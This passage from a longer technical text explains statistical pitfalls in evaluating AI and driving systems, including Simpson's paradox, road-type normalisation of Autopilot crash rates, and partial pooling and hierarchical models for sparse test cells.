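| Day | 90 / 100 | 0.90 | 98 / 125 | 0.87 |
| Night | 60 / 200 | 0.40 | 24 / 25 | 0.38 |
| Total | 150 / 300 | 0.60 | 122 / 150 | 0.70 |

A has the higher F1 in both cells but the lower total F1. The total F1 averages the cell values with weights $m+r$, so a detector that reports a lot at night gives its own night result more weight. With equal weights, A would lead again, by 0.65 to 0.63. A tester can also avoid the problem by reporting misses per pedestrian and false alarms per image, because the test set fixes both denominators.

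The odds ratio, which Abdel-Aty and Ding used for crashes at dawn and dusk, can fall outside the range of its cell values when computed from the totals, even if both systems face the same mix of conditions. Suppose two systems fail on 50% and 20% of easy demands and on 80% and 50% of hard ones, and each faces as many easy demands as hard ones. The odds ratio is 4 in both cells but only 3.4 for the totals of 65% and 35%. This problem is milder than a reversal, which can't happen when the mixes are equal, and the difference is negligible when failures are rare.

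### Which figure to believe

Model A's maker will quote the cell rates and model B's maker the total. Both are correct, so choosing between them requires information that is not in the table. According to Pearl, that information is causal. Comparing the models cell by cell is right if the model doesn't influence which cells its demands fall into and the split removes every association between model and failures that the model doesn't cause, such as one due to a maker's preference for testing at night. A split by a feature that the model can't influence may still mislead if it leaves such an association in place or creates a new one.

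Choosing A instead of B doesn't change how much of the driving happens at night. Pearl proves that if an action raises the probability of an event in every subgroup, it must also raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. So if lighting is the only relevant difference between the two makers' tests, a buyer who replaces B with A on the same streets will have fewer misses in total, whatever the share of night driving. In this case the cell rates rank the makers correctly, and the raw totals are misleading.

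Pearl's example shows how the same numbers can support the opposite choice. Of 80 patients, 40 took a drug and 40 did not. The recovery rate was 50% with the drug and 40% without it.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Second group | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

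If the first group is men and the second is women, the drug is harmful. Men recover more often anyway and took the drug more often, and the drug cannot have changed anyone's sex. But suppose the groups are patients with good and poor blood pressure after treatment, and nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. Then the drug apparently moved patients into the group that recovers more often, since 30 of the 40 treated patients are in it and only 10 of the 40 untreated ones. The total includes this benefit, which the comparison within groups leaves out, so the total is the right guide and patients should take the drug.

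The detector example changes in the same way if "day" becomes "slow approach", "night" becomes "fast approach", and the two models are complete driving systems on the same roads. System B now approaches 90% of pedestrians slowly, while system A approaches 90% of them fast. A handles each speed slightly better, but B hits fewer people because it drives more carefully, so the fair comparison is between the overall rates, 0.98% for B and 2.75% for A. Fog and darkness are suitable cells for comparing systems because driving software doesn't cause them. Speed, following distance and choice of lane depend partly on the software, so comparing systems only within such cells gives a cautious system no credit for its caution.

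Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object that the right table can also depend on the question, even when the data and the context stay the same. Berkeley's 1973 admissions illustrate this. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, report that 44% of men and 35% of women got in, although women had the higher admission rate in all but two of the departments they show. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. When Buyl and De Bie weighted each department by its total number of applicants, women had the higher overall admission rate.

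The standardised figure helps show whether departments favoured men, while the total shows whether a woman who applied was less likely to get in for any reason, including how many places her chosen subject had. Pearl accepts a similar distinction between predicting and acting. Someone who knows only that a patient took the drug should expect a better chance of recovery, because the patient is probably a man. Likewise, an insurer predicting next year's claims from fleets that will keep driving where they drive now should use the raw totals.

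### A further split can reverse the result again

Standardising by day and night made model A look better. Suppose the testers also recorded whether each pedestrian was near or far away.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Day, near | 2 of 900 missed (0.2%) | 3 of 3,000 missed (0.1%) |
| Day, far | 3 of 100 missed (3.0%) | 60 of 6,000 missed (1.0%) |
| Night, near | 160 of 8,000 missed (2.0%) | 3 of 200 missed (1.5%) |
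| Night, far | 110 of 1,000 missed (11%) | 32 of 800 missed (4.0%) |

These counts add up to the earlier ones, but now B is better in every cell. Most of B's pedestrians were far away and most of A's were near, so A had the easier tests both by day and at night. If 80% of real encounters happen by day and half the pedestrians in each kind of light are far away, A's overall failure rate is 2.6% and B's is 1.0%.

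Splitting by yet another feature can reverse the result again. Pearl gives an example in which students who smoke get higher grades. After adjusting for age, smokers might have lower grades in every age group, and after also adjusting for parents' income they might have higher grades again. He also describes a simulated model in which each of five successive splits reverses the result, and the correct answer alternates between the finer and the coarser table. A split can remove a bias or create one. It can create one when the feature depends on two hidden causes, one that also affects the choice of treatment and another that also affects the outcome. A finer partition is therefore not always closer to the truth, even with unlimited data.

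If the cells were homogeneous, splitting them further by known features could not reverse the comparison. Testing can't prove homogeneity, so it is still safer to compare two models on the same test set. Where that is impossible, as with fleets on public roads, randomly assigning vehicles to routes balances all conditions on average, including unrecorded ones.

### Noise in sparse cells

The example has so far treated the observed rates as the true ones, but A's lead by day is based on five of the 68 daytime misses. If both models had the same daytime failure rate, A would have five or fewer about 31% of the time. If they had the same failure rate at night, B would have 35 or more of the 305 night misses about 22% of the time. Standardised to 80% day, A's lead is 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.23. The 1.77-point gap between the totals is far too large to be chance, but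 it reflects the models' different mixes of day and night.

Chance can produce an apparent Simpson's reversal. Suppose two models are equally good in each cell, but one is tested on a much harder mix of conditions. That model will almost certainly have the worse total, yet it has about an even chance of looking better in each cell, so it will look better in both about a quarter of the time.

With more cells, chance is more likely to hide a real reversal. If one model is truly better in each of ten cells by one standard error, it will appear ahead in any given cell 84% of the time, but in all ten only 18% of the time. An assessor who accepts a reversal only when the same model is ahead in every cell will miss most reversals in a fine partition. The standardised difference and its standard error are a better test of which model is better overall. Buyl and De Bie note the same loss of statistical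 power when fairness checks on algorithms cover every combination of personal traits.

Reversals can also come and go as data accumulate. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that a growing set of results can alternate forever between a reversal and agreement. Their proof constructs such a sequence, so it doesn't show that this happens often. If no two failure rates are equal, the alternation can continue forever only if the rates or the mixes of conditions keep changing. Such changes are a realistic concern for a fleet that regularly receives new software and moves into new cities.

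### Driver assistance and road type

Crash statistics for cars with driver assistance are prone to this problem because drivers use the assistance mainly on easier roads. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly reports of the distance between crashes for cars with Autopilot switched on and for cars with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) analysed eleven of these reports, up to March 2021, and found that the crash rate was 43% lower on average with Autopilot.

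However, about 93% of Autopilot's miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles with safety features only. Goodall took these shares from a study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas, and counted every road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or more as a freeway. Tesla didn't publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall assumed that the crash rate per mile, both with Autopilot and with safety features only, was 2.01 times as high off the freeway as on it, as in a national study of human drivers.

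This assumption is enough to estimate the missing cell rates. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If $f$ is its crash rate on freeways, then

$$0.93f+0.07\cdot2.01f=23.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\approx22.32 .$$

In the national study, 28% of the miles were on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate is $(0.28+0.72\cdot2.01)\cdot22.32\approx38.6$. The same steps raise the rate for driving with only safety features from 48.8 to 49.5. The gap in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%, and the average gap over all eleven quarters falls from 43% to 10%.

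On average, then, the gap shrinks but does not reverse. It does reverse in two quarters of 2019, when Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was 7% and 9% higher. This happened because its raw rate in those quarters was only 33% and 32% lower, whereas under Goodall's assumptions the difference in road mix would make it 37% lower even if Autopilot had no effect on safety.

The remaining 10% depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 2.01. Goodall calculated that ratio from crashes severe enough to report to the police, the category that seemed closest to Tesla's, which counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. In the national study, airbag crashes alone were slightly more frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26). With those rates, road type would explain none of Autopilot's advantage. But the study covered only about 35 million miles, so the two rates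 are based on about nine crashes in total and are much too uncertain to use.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners are mostly between 40 and 74, and only 0.7% are under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. Matching the age mix of all drivers raises the estimated crash rates by about 11%. Goodall uses the same owners' ages for driving with and without Autopilot, so both rates rise by the same percentage and the ratio between them doesn't change. The adjustment would matter for a comparison with the general public, but Goodall considered that comparison impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear.

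Assisted miles may be easier than other miles even within the freeway cell. Goodall mentions that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave the freeway, which are riskier moments, and that some safety features don't work in rain or snow. The 10% is therefore not a reliable estimate of Autopilot's effect, but the study shows that most of the 43% could come from where people use it.

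### Separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets

Better data on road types have since become available. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) uses public crash reports and mileage for 2023 to calculate crash rates for human drivers in five urban areas in the United States, separating freeways from surface streets, meaning all other roads. Depending on the area, injury crashes per mile were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent on surface streets as on freeways, and fatal crashes were 1.2 to 5.3 times as frequent.

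The range for injury crashes includes Goodall's ratio, but it is wide enough to change the result. With a ratio of 1.7, the average adjusted crash rate with Autopilot would be 19% lower than without it. With a ratio of 2.8, it would be 14% higher, and at about 2.3 the two rates would be equal. Injury crashes in five urban areas differ from Tesla's crashes nationwide, so these figures only indicate how sensitive the 10% is to the ratio.

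Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, set out to provide benchmarks for automated vehicles. They warn that a single benchmark for all roads can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and two on surface streets, and drive equally far on both, for a combined rate of 1.5. An automated fleet that matches human drivers on each type of road would look 33% safer than them if it drove only on freeways and 33% more dangerous if it drove only on surface streets. When they wrote, nearly all automated driving was on surface streets, so separate benchmarks made existing fleets look better. Waymo had an interest in that result, but the data are public, and separate benchmarks would make a company that moves onto freeways look worse than a combined one would.

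The city matters as well as the road type. Freeway injury crashes were almost 3.5 times as frequent in Atlanta as in Phoenix, at 2.4 and 0.7 per million miles. A fleet in Phoenix could therefore have three times the crash rate of local drivers and still look safe compared with Atlanta's rate.

Each benchmark also needs its own evidence from the automated fleet. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from human drivers at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 25% reduction in freeway crashes would take 21 to 75 million freeway miles for police-reported crashes, depending on the area, and 8.4 to 21.4 billion for fatal crashes. Even a 75% reduction in fatal crashes would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles to detect. Freeways require more miles than surface streets because freeway crashes are rarer.

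## Partial pooling: estimating each cell with help from the others

An assessor with a sparse cell can use *partial pooling*, which takes a weighted average of the cell's own failure rate (*no pooling*) and a common rate for all cells (*complete pooling*). The more tests the cell has, the more weight its own rate gets. Statisticians call the pull toward the common rate *shrinkage*.

### The beta-binomial model

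The simplest version has two levels. On the lower level, cell $i$ has $n_i$ trials, and each fails independently with probability $\lambda_i$, so the number of failures $k_i$ follows a binomial distribution. On the upper level, the cell rates themselves vary, and they all come from one common beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1:

$$k_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i,\lambda_i),\qquad \lambda_i \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\bigr).$$

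The mean $\mu$ is the average cell rate. The strength $\nu$ determines how closely the cells cluster around it, since the standard deviation of the cell rates is

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\nu+1}}.$$

With a mean of 0.35 and a strength of 20, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so most cells have failure rates between 25% and 45%.

Once the tests are in, Bayes' rule combines the two levels. The updated distribution of $\lambda_i$ is again a beta distribution, and its mean is

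$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{k_i+\mu\nu}{n_i+\nu}=\frac{n_i}{n_i+\nu}\cdot\frac{k_i}{n_i}+\frac{\nu}{n_i+\nu}\cdot\mu .$$

The strength therefore acts like a number of imaginary trials that fail at the average rate. CUBICS adds two imaginary trials whatever happened in the other cells, whereas partial pooling takes both the number of trials and their failure rate from those cells.

The next table applies the formula to the miss counts from CUBICS, with a strength of 20 chosen for illustration. The mean is 0.35 for people and 0.34 for trucks.

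| Cell | Missed / trials | Raw rate | Isolated prior (CUBICS) | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, clear, daytime | 1,484 / 4,242 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Persons, rain, night | 157 / 375 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Persons, fog, dawn or dusk | 17 / 22 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trucks, fog, night | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the calculation is $(17+0.35\cdot20)/(22+20)=24/42$. The cell's own data have slightly more than half the weight, and the estimate falls by 20 percentage points. The clear-day estimate doesn't change because its raw rate equals the mean, but it would hardly change anyway, since the cell's own data have 99.5% of the weight. If the detector had missed half of those 4,242 people, pooling would move the estimate only from 50% to 49.9%.

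The difference between the two priors is clearest for the truck. The CUBICS estimate of 0.67 uses no data from the other trucks. The partially pooled estimate of 0.37 is close to their average, which is reasonable after a single trial, but 95% of its weight comes from other conditions, so it is hardly a measurement of trucks in fog at night.

For fog at dawn or dusk, the central 95% of the updated distribution runs from about 42% to 72%, while the exact 95% interval from the 22 results alone runs from 55% to 92%. The new range excludes the raw rate of 77% because a rate that high would be about four standard deviations from the mean of the assumed distribution. The estimate is therefore reliable only if fog belongs to the same distribution as the other cells.

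The formula also treats the 22 people as independent trials. With a correlation of 0.3 within one photograph, they are equivalent to only three independent trials, and the estimate is 0.41. An assessor should therefore calculate the effective sample size before pooling, so that dependent trials do not get too much weight.

### Why this weight

The weight $n_i/(n_i+\nu)$ follows from the same trade-off that decides between a cell's own rate and the average rate. Averaged over all cells that the beta distribution could produce, the squared error of the cell's own rate is $\tau^2\nu/n$, and the squared error of the common rate is $\tau^2$. An average with weight $w$ on the cell's own rate has the squared error

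$$w^2\,\frac{\tau^2\nu}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\tau^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=n/(n+\nu)$, the weight from Bayes' rule, and leaves an average squared error of $\tau^2\nu/(n+\nu)$. The typical errors below are the square roots of these averages for a mean of 0.35 and a strength of 20.

| Trials in the cell | Own rate | Common rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5 points | 10.4 points | 10.2 points |
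| 22 | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 375 | 2.4 points | 10.4 points | 2.3 points |

On average, partial pooling is never worse than the better of the common rate and the cell's own rate, but it's much better only when the cell's number of trials is close to the pooling strength. With one trial, the partially pooled estimate is nearly the same as the common rate, and with 375 it's nearly the same as the cell's own rate.

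These errors are averages over cells, so partial pooling can do worse than the raw rate in a cell that is unusual. If the detector's true miss rate in fog at dawn or dusk were 77%, the partially pooled estimate from 22 trials would have a typical error of about 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for the raw rate. An assessor who cares mainly about this one cell should not choose a method by its average error.

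### Estimating the mean and the strength

Real data don't come with a mean and a strength, so the assessor has to estimate both. The mean is the easier one, because every trial says something about it. The strength depends on how much the true cell rates differ, and observed rates differ more than true rates because of chance. If all cells have $n$ trials and the variance between their observed rates is $V$, subtracting the part due to chance gives

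$$\tau^2=\frac{V-\mu(1-\mu)/n}{1-1/n},\qquad \nu=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2}-1 .$$

With 50 trials per cell, a mean of 0.35 and an observed variance of 0.0152, the strength is about 20. If $V$ is smaller than chance alone would produce, the usual rule sets $\tau^2$ to zero, which makes the strength infinite and pools the cells completely.

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the mean and the strength from the data, either in this way or by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable, and then treat them as known. A *full Bayesian* analysis gives the mean and the strength their own prior distribution and averages the cell estimates over their plausible values. It takes longer to compute, but its intervals include the uncertainty about the strength, which empirical Bayes intervals omit unless the assessor corrects them.

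This uncertainty is large when there are few cells, because each cell supplies only one observation of how much cells differ. Suppose the true strength is 20 and an assessor has five cells with 50 trials each. Under a normal approximation to the observed rates, the estimated strength will be between 5 and infinity in 95% of such experiments, and infinite in about one in eight. More trials per cell would not remove the problem, because the estimate would still range from about 7 to 170 even if the assessor knew all five cell rates exactly. With 50 cells of 50 trials each, the range is 12 to 42.

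The choice matters most for the sparse cells, which are the reason for pooling in the first place.

| Strength | Standard deviation of cell rates | Persons, fog, dawn or dusk | Trucks, fog, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.5 points | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 19.5 points | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 10.4 points | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

With few cells, the prior on the strength largely decides the result, so a full prior does not avoid the choice. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) fits the beta-binomial model to image-recognition models tested on many tasks. It gives the imaginary successes and failures each an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. But this prior has an average strength of 20,000 trials,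 with only about a one in 20,000 chance that the strength is below 100. Data from many well-tested tasks can outweigh this prior, but with only five sparse cells the prior would dominate and the estimates would be close to complete pooling.

An informative prior can determine the conclusion. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, model A answers half of the questions correctly in each of three tasks. Model B is equally good on two tasks and slightly better, at 52.5%, on the third, which has only 200 questions. Their hierarchical model uses a prior centred on 50% for A and one centred on 52.5% for B, each equivalent to about 4,000 questions. It correctly finds B better, whereas resampling the test results gives an interval for the difference that includes zero. With A's prior for both models, the hierarchical model's interval would also include zero, running from about −0.010 to 0.007.

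### Weather and lighting as separate effects

The beta-binomial model treats the cells as exchangeable, but assessors usually expect fog to be harder than sunshine, and they know that fog by day and fog at night have something in common. A regression model can use this. It describes the logit of the failure rate, $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, as a sum of effects. For weather $w$ and lighting $l$,

$$\operatorname{logit}\lambda_{wl}=\beta+a_w+b_l+c_{wl}.$$

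Here $\beta$ is a baseline, $a_w$ the effect of the weather, $b_l$ the effect of the lighting, and $c_{wl}$ an *interaction*, the additional effect specific to one combination of weather and lighting. The logit keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. Each effect adds to the logit, so it multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor.

Without interactions, the model would need only 13 parameters (one baseline and 12 effects) for the earlier partition into 360 cells by five conditions. Every foggy test helps to estimate the fog effect, whatever the lighting, and the model gives estimates even for untested combinations of conditions.

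Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians on clear days, 34% on clear nights and 10% on foggy days (invented figures), and there are no tests in fog at night. The odds of a miss are 0.042 on clear days. Fog multiplies them by 2.7 and night by 12.4, so without an interaction the odds in fog at night are 1.37, which is a miss rate of 58%. Adding the effects in percentage points instead of logits would give 40%, so what "no interaction" means depends on the scale.

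If the interaction between darkness and fog is $+1$ on the logit scale, perhaps because headlights reflected from the fog make the combination worse, the miss rate is 79%. If it is $-1$, perhaps because darkness already hides most of what fog would hide, the miss rate is 34%. Data from the three tested cells can't distinguish these cases, because estimating the baseline and the two effects uses all three.

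A hierarchical model handles this by treating the interactions as draws from a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation estimated from the combinations that were tested. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the 95% range for fog at night is 43% to 71%, even if the other effects are known exactly. If it is 1, the range is 16% to 91%, and the prediction is of little use. A model that leaves out the interactions understates this uncertainty.

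When the untested cell gets its first tests, its estimate moves from the regression's prediction towards its own rate. Estimates for sparse cells that already have tests also lie between the regression's prediction and the cell's own rate. If a regression predicted 55% for fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate with a pooling strength of 20 would be 67%, compared with 57% using the common mean of 35%.

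A simulation by Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, shows how missing interactions can harm estimates. They simulated five million people, scored them with six imaginary models for predicting heart disease, and then estimated each model's performance in demographic groups from samples of 10,000 people or fewer. They modelled the distribution of the scores, rather than right and wrong answers, and calculated the performance measures from that distribution.

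In each of the six simulations by Miller and colleagues, at least one regression model was more accurate on average than the raw group figures. In the four without interactions, a simple additive regression did better than one with all pairwise interactions. In the two with interactions, the additive regression was much worse than the raw figures at estimating how well the scores ranked people, even in some of the larger groups. A check on held-out data exposed the bad fit, and Miller and colleagues advise returning to the raw figures when a regression fails it. However, a sparse cell has little data to hold out, so the check is least reliable for the cells that most need pooling.

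One can also test for interactions directly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) compare a regression on race and gender alone with one that adds their combinations, to see whether a group such as Black women has errors that the two separate effects don't explain. They caution that a non-significant result may only mean that the sample is too small. They found no detectable differences between groups in the rate at which their system missed patients who returned to hospital, but did not conclude that the groups were equal because the intervals were so wide.

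### From small areas to machine learning

Partial pooling began in statistics. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator that pulls several noisy averages towards a common value. With three or more averages, its expected total squared error is smaller than that of the raw averages, whatever the true values are. In 1979, Fay and Herriot applied the idea to census data to estimate incomes in small places where few people had been surveyed, shrinking each place's own figure towards a regression prediction. Their method became a standard tool of *small-area estimation*, which produces estimates for districts whose own survey samples are too small to be reliable.

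Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty with reliable equipment. A single power plant may see hardly any failures of its emergency generators even if it tests them often, while other plants have similar but not identical generators. Each plant is like a cell in an operating-condition partition. NUREG/CR-6823, a parameter estimation handbook that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2003, covers empirical Bayes and full hierarchical models for combining the plants' failure records.

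### How much accuracy pooling gained

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of an estimate for a small group by treating the results on a large dataset as the truth, then estimating them again from a small sample. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) did this for four small language models on sets of multiple-choice questions, repeating the sampling 1,000 times. Each dataset had between about 40 and more than 200 groups, which were mostly topics.

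They compared three estimates of a model's accuracy on each topic. The first was the raw average, and the second was a prediction from a machine-learning regression that used the other topics and models. The third was an empirical Bayes estimate, which weights the first two by

$$\frac{A}{\sigma_g^2+A}\ \text{ for the raw average and }\ \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+A}\ \text{ for the prediction.}$$

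Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the raw average in group $g$, and $A$ is the typical squared gap between the true rates and the predictions. The rule is the same as in the beta-binomial model, except that the regression's prediction replaces the common mean.

The empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error on average 30% below that of the raw averages and 20% below that of the regression, and their 95% confidence intervals were on average 20% narrower. In most cases the intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, somewhat short of the stated 95%. The coverage guarantee also applies only to the average over all groups, so intervals for unusual groups may miss the true value more often.

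When Fogliato and colleagues gave every group the same number of questions, the median errors relative to the raw averages were as follows.

| Questions per group | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

In the beta-binomial model, the corresponding ratio is $n/(n+\nu)$, so a ratio of 0.81 with ten questions implies a strength of only about two imaginary questions. This comparison is rough, since errors in fitting the regression reduce the gain. It suggests that the topics differed too much for data from other topics to replace many questions, and that assuming a strength of 20 would need evidence.

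With 50 questions per group, pooling was still more accurate than the raw averages, but it was less accurate on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a collection with mostly large groups. On those tasks, the raw averages had a mean squared error of 0.0010, the empirical Bayes estimates 0.0016 and the regression 0.0195. If the model's assumptions had held, empirical Bayes would have given the regression only about 5% of the weight and should have been slightly more accurate than the raw averages. It may have been less accurate because it uses a single value of $A$ for all groups, which is too small for groups where the prediction is far off.

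On two of the fairness datasets in the same study, which had fewer than ten groups, the regression alone did better than empirical Bayes, probably because there were too few groups to estimate $A$. Both still beat the raw averages. Fogliato and colleagues also removed the regression's inputs one at a time. The identity of the language model and its stated confidence mattered most, and the content of the questions hardly mattered. The regression was thus pulling each topic towards the language model's general level and had learned little about which topics resemble each other.

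Herlihy and colleagues worked with hospital records of diabetes patients. They treated 73,988 admissions as the ground truth and drew samples of 5,000, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Their regression includes an effect for each race, age band and gender, plus one for each of the 32 groups, and a penalty keeps the effects small. Without the penalty, the estimates equal the raw rates, and with a very large penalty, all groups get the same rate, so the penalty has the same role as the strength.

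Across 20 samples, this regression, empirical Bayes and a James-Stein estimator were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially in small groups. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The method of Miller and colleagues had the narrowest intervals, but they contained the true value much less often than claimed.

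### Borrowing from other users of the same system

Other people's tests can also improve the estimate for a sparse cell. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where several customers use the same AI model and each test it on their own data. Its method is a hierarchical model with a separate variance for each kind of effect, such as sex, age and the combination of the two. The method sets these variances by minimising an estimate of the error that doesn't require a separate test set. Customers need to share only group averages and counts, not individual records.

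In one experiment, a model trained to predict incomes in California was evaluated in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. When the estimate for each place also used results from the others, the typical error was half that of the raw group averages, and the estimates improved in 48 of the 50 places. In speech recognition, adding a second customer's data was enough to beat every method that used only one customer's data. A maker of pedestrian detectors could try the same with results from several cities, if the detector and the definition of a miss are the same everywhere.

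Most of the benefit came from adding effects for single attributes, which improved the estimates substantially. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse when there was only one customer and made no difference when there were many. With extremely little data, one common rate for all groups was sometimes best, as expected from the earlier error formulas.

Khodak and colleagues left groups with fewer than 40 records out of their comparison because the true values for those groups were too uncertain, so the comparison provides no evidence about the smallest groups. They also point out that pooling makes groups look more alike than they are, which could hide unfairness, and urge users to look at the intervals as well as the estimates.

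These results are less independent than they seem, because Miller and colleagues, Herlihy and colleagues, and Khodak and colleagues all used the same collection of diabetes records, and the last two teams share two members. The groups in all four studies were mostly topics, clusters of similar images or demographic groups. None of the studies tested partial pooling on cells of weather and lighting, where Herd and colleagues suggested using it, so it is still unknown how strongly a detector's failure rates cluster across such conditions.

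### Hierarchical models in AI testing since 2025

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It fits regression models of the kind described above to AI test results arranged in levels, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject and subjects within a field. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for costly tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

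Their first worked example, however, has plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gives a success rate of 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. Intervals calculated from the raw counts in the usual way are almost the same, so there was nothing for pooling to improve, as with the clear-day cell. Luettgau and colleagues consider the ordinary standard errors too narrow by comparison, but a 95% interval is about four standard errors wide.

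With only 20 coding questions and two fields, the model's prior would pull both estimates strongly towards each other. The prior for the standard deviation between fields has a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. For success rates near 50%, a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to adding about 400 imaginary questions, so 20 real ones would get about 5% of the weight. The two fields in fact differ by almost 1.8 on the logit scale, and with thousands of questions the data outweigh the prior.

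The overall rate in the example is also halfway between the two fields' rates, while the plain average over all questions is about 78%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the plain average as an overestimate. But weighting the fields equally also assumes an operational profile, and a hierarchical model can't determine how much coding and reasoning a user will ask for.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report* (2026), the estimates for the wider population of similar questions were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. NIST adds that the narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which an evaluator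 can check using the model.

The same analysis can distinguish between cells that have equal rates. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from one benchmark. Difficulty varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables, while the models were less consistent across repeated answers to the same question on formal logic. Rerunning the same questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the logic task than for the table problems, where a tester mainly needs new questions.

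Other recent work uses pooling for different purposes or avoids it. *Don't Pass@k* gives each test item its own prior and estimates each one separately, much as CUBICS does for cells. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which concerns ending a test early to save money, uses hierarchical models to check whether the shortened test leads to the same conclusions as the full 2,000 trials. Where a single cell's comparison is undecided, shrinkage towards the other cells settles it. This saves tests, but the conclusion for that cell then depends partly on data from the others.

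*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small test sets, uses only methods without priors, although it acknowledges that one of its own recommendations for intervals supports Bayesian methods. Evaluators who agree that a small sample needs an interval thus still disagree about whether to use priors at all.

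## Can an estimate borrowed from other cells support a safety claim?

With a strength of 20, partial pooling lowers the estimated miss rate for people in fog at dawn or dusk from 77% to 57%. An assessor who wants to use the 57% in a safety case must rely on three premises, all of which are doubtful for fog. The first is that the cells are exchangeable, so results from one are evidence about the others. The second is that the tested cells show how much cells differ, so the assessor knows how much weight to give the others. The third is that underestimating the miss rate does as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount, so the best estimate is the one with the smallest expected squared error.

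### Fog and the other conditions

Partial pooling assumes that the cells are exchangeable, which doesn't follow from the demands within each cell being exchangeable. Medical researchers who pool results across studies rely on the same assumption, as *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) explains, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes it as reasonable for many groups of patients. It isn't reasonable for fog, because assessors know beforehand that fog hides pedestrians from a camera. The beta-binomial model doesn't use this knowledge and pulls the fog estimate towards an average that comes mostly from easier conditions, so pooling predictably makes fog look safer than it is.

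For example, Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, publishes each hospital's estimated 30-day death rate for heart attack patients on its Hospital Compare website. Nationally, about 15% of heart attack patients who reach a hospital alive die within 30 days. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examines the model behind these estimates, using 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals. The model adjusts for patients' risk factors and assumes that the remaining differences between hospitals follow one normal distribution, so its estimates for hospitals with few patients are close to the national average.

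But earlier research had mostly found higher death rates at small hospitals, even after adjusting for the patients' risks, and Medicare's own data clearly showed the same pattern. George and colleagues conclude that the average risk shown for small hospitals is a mistake. No single small hospital has enough patients to reveal the error. It became obvious only when they added up the predicted deaths for all small hospitals and compared the total with the actual deaths.

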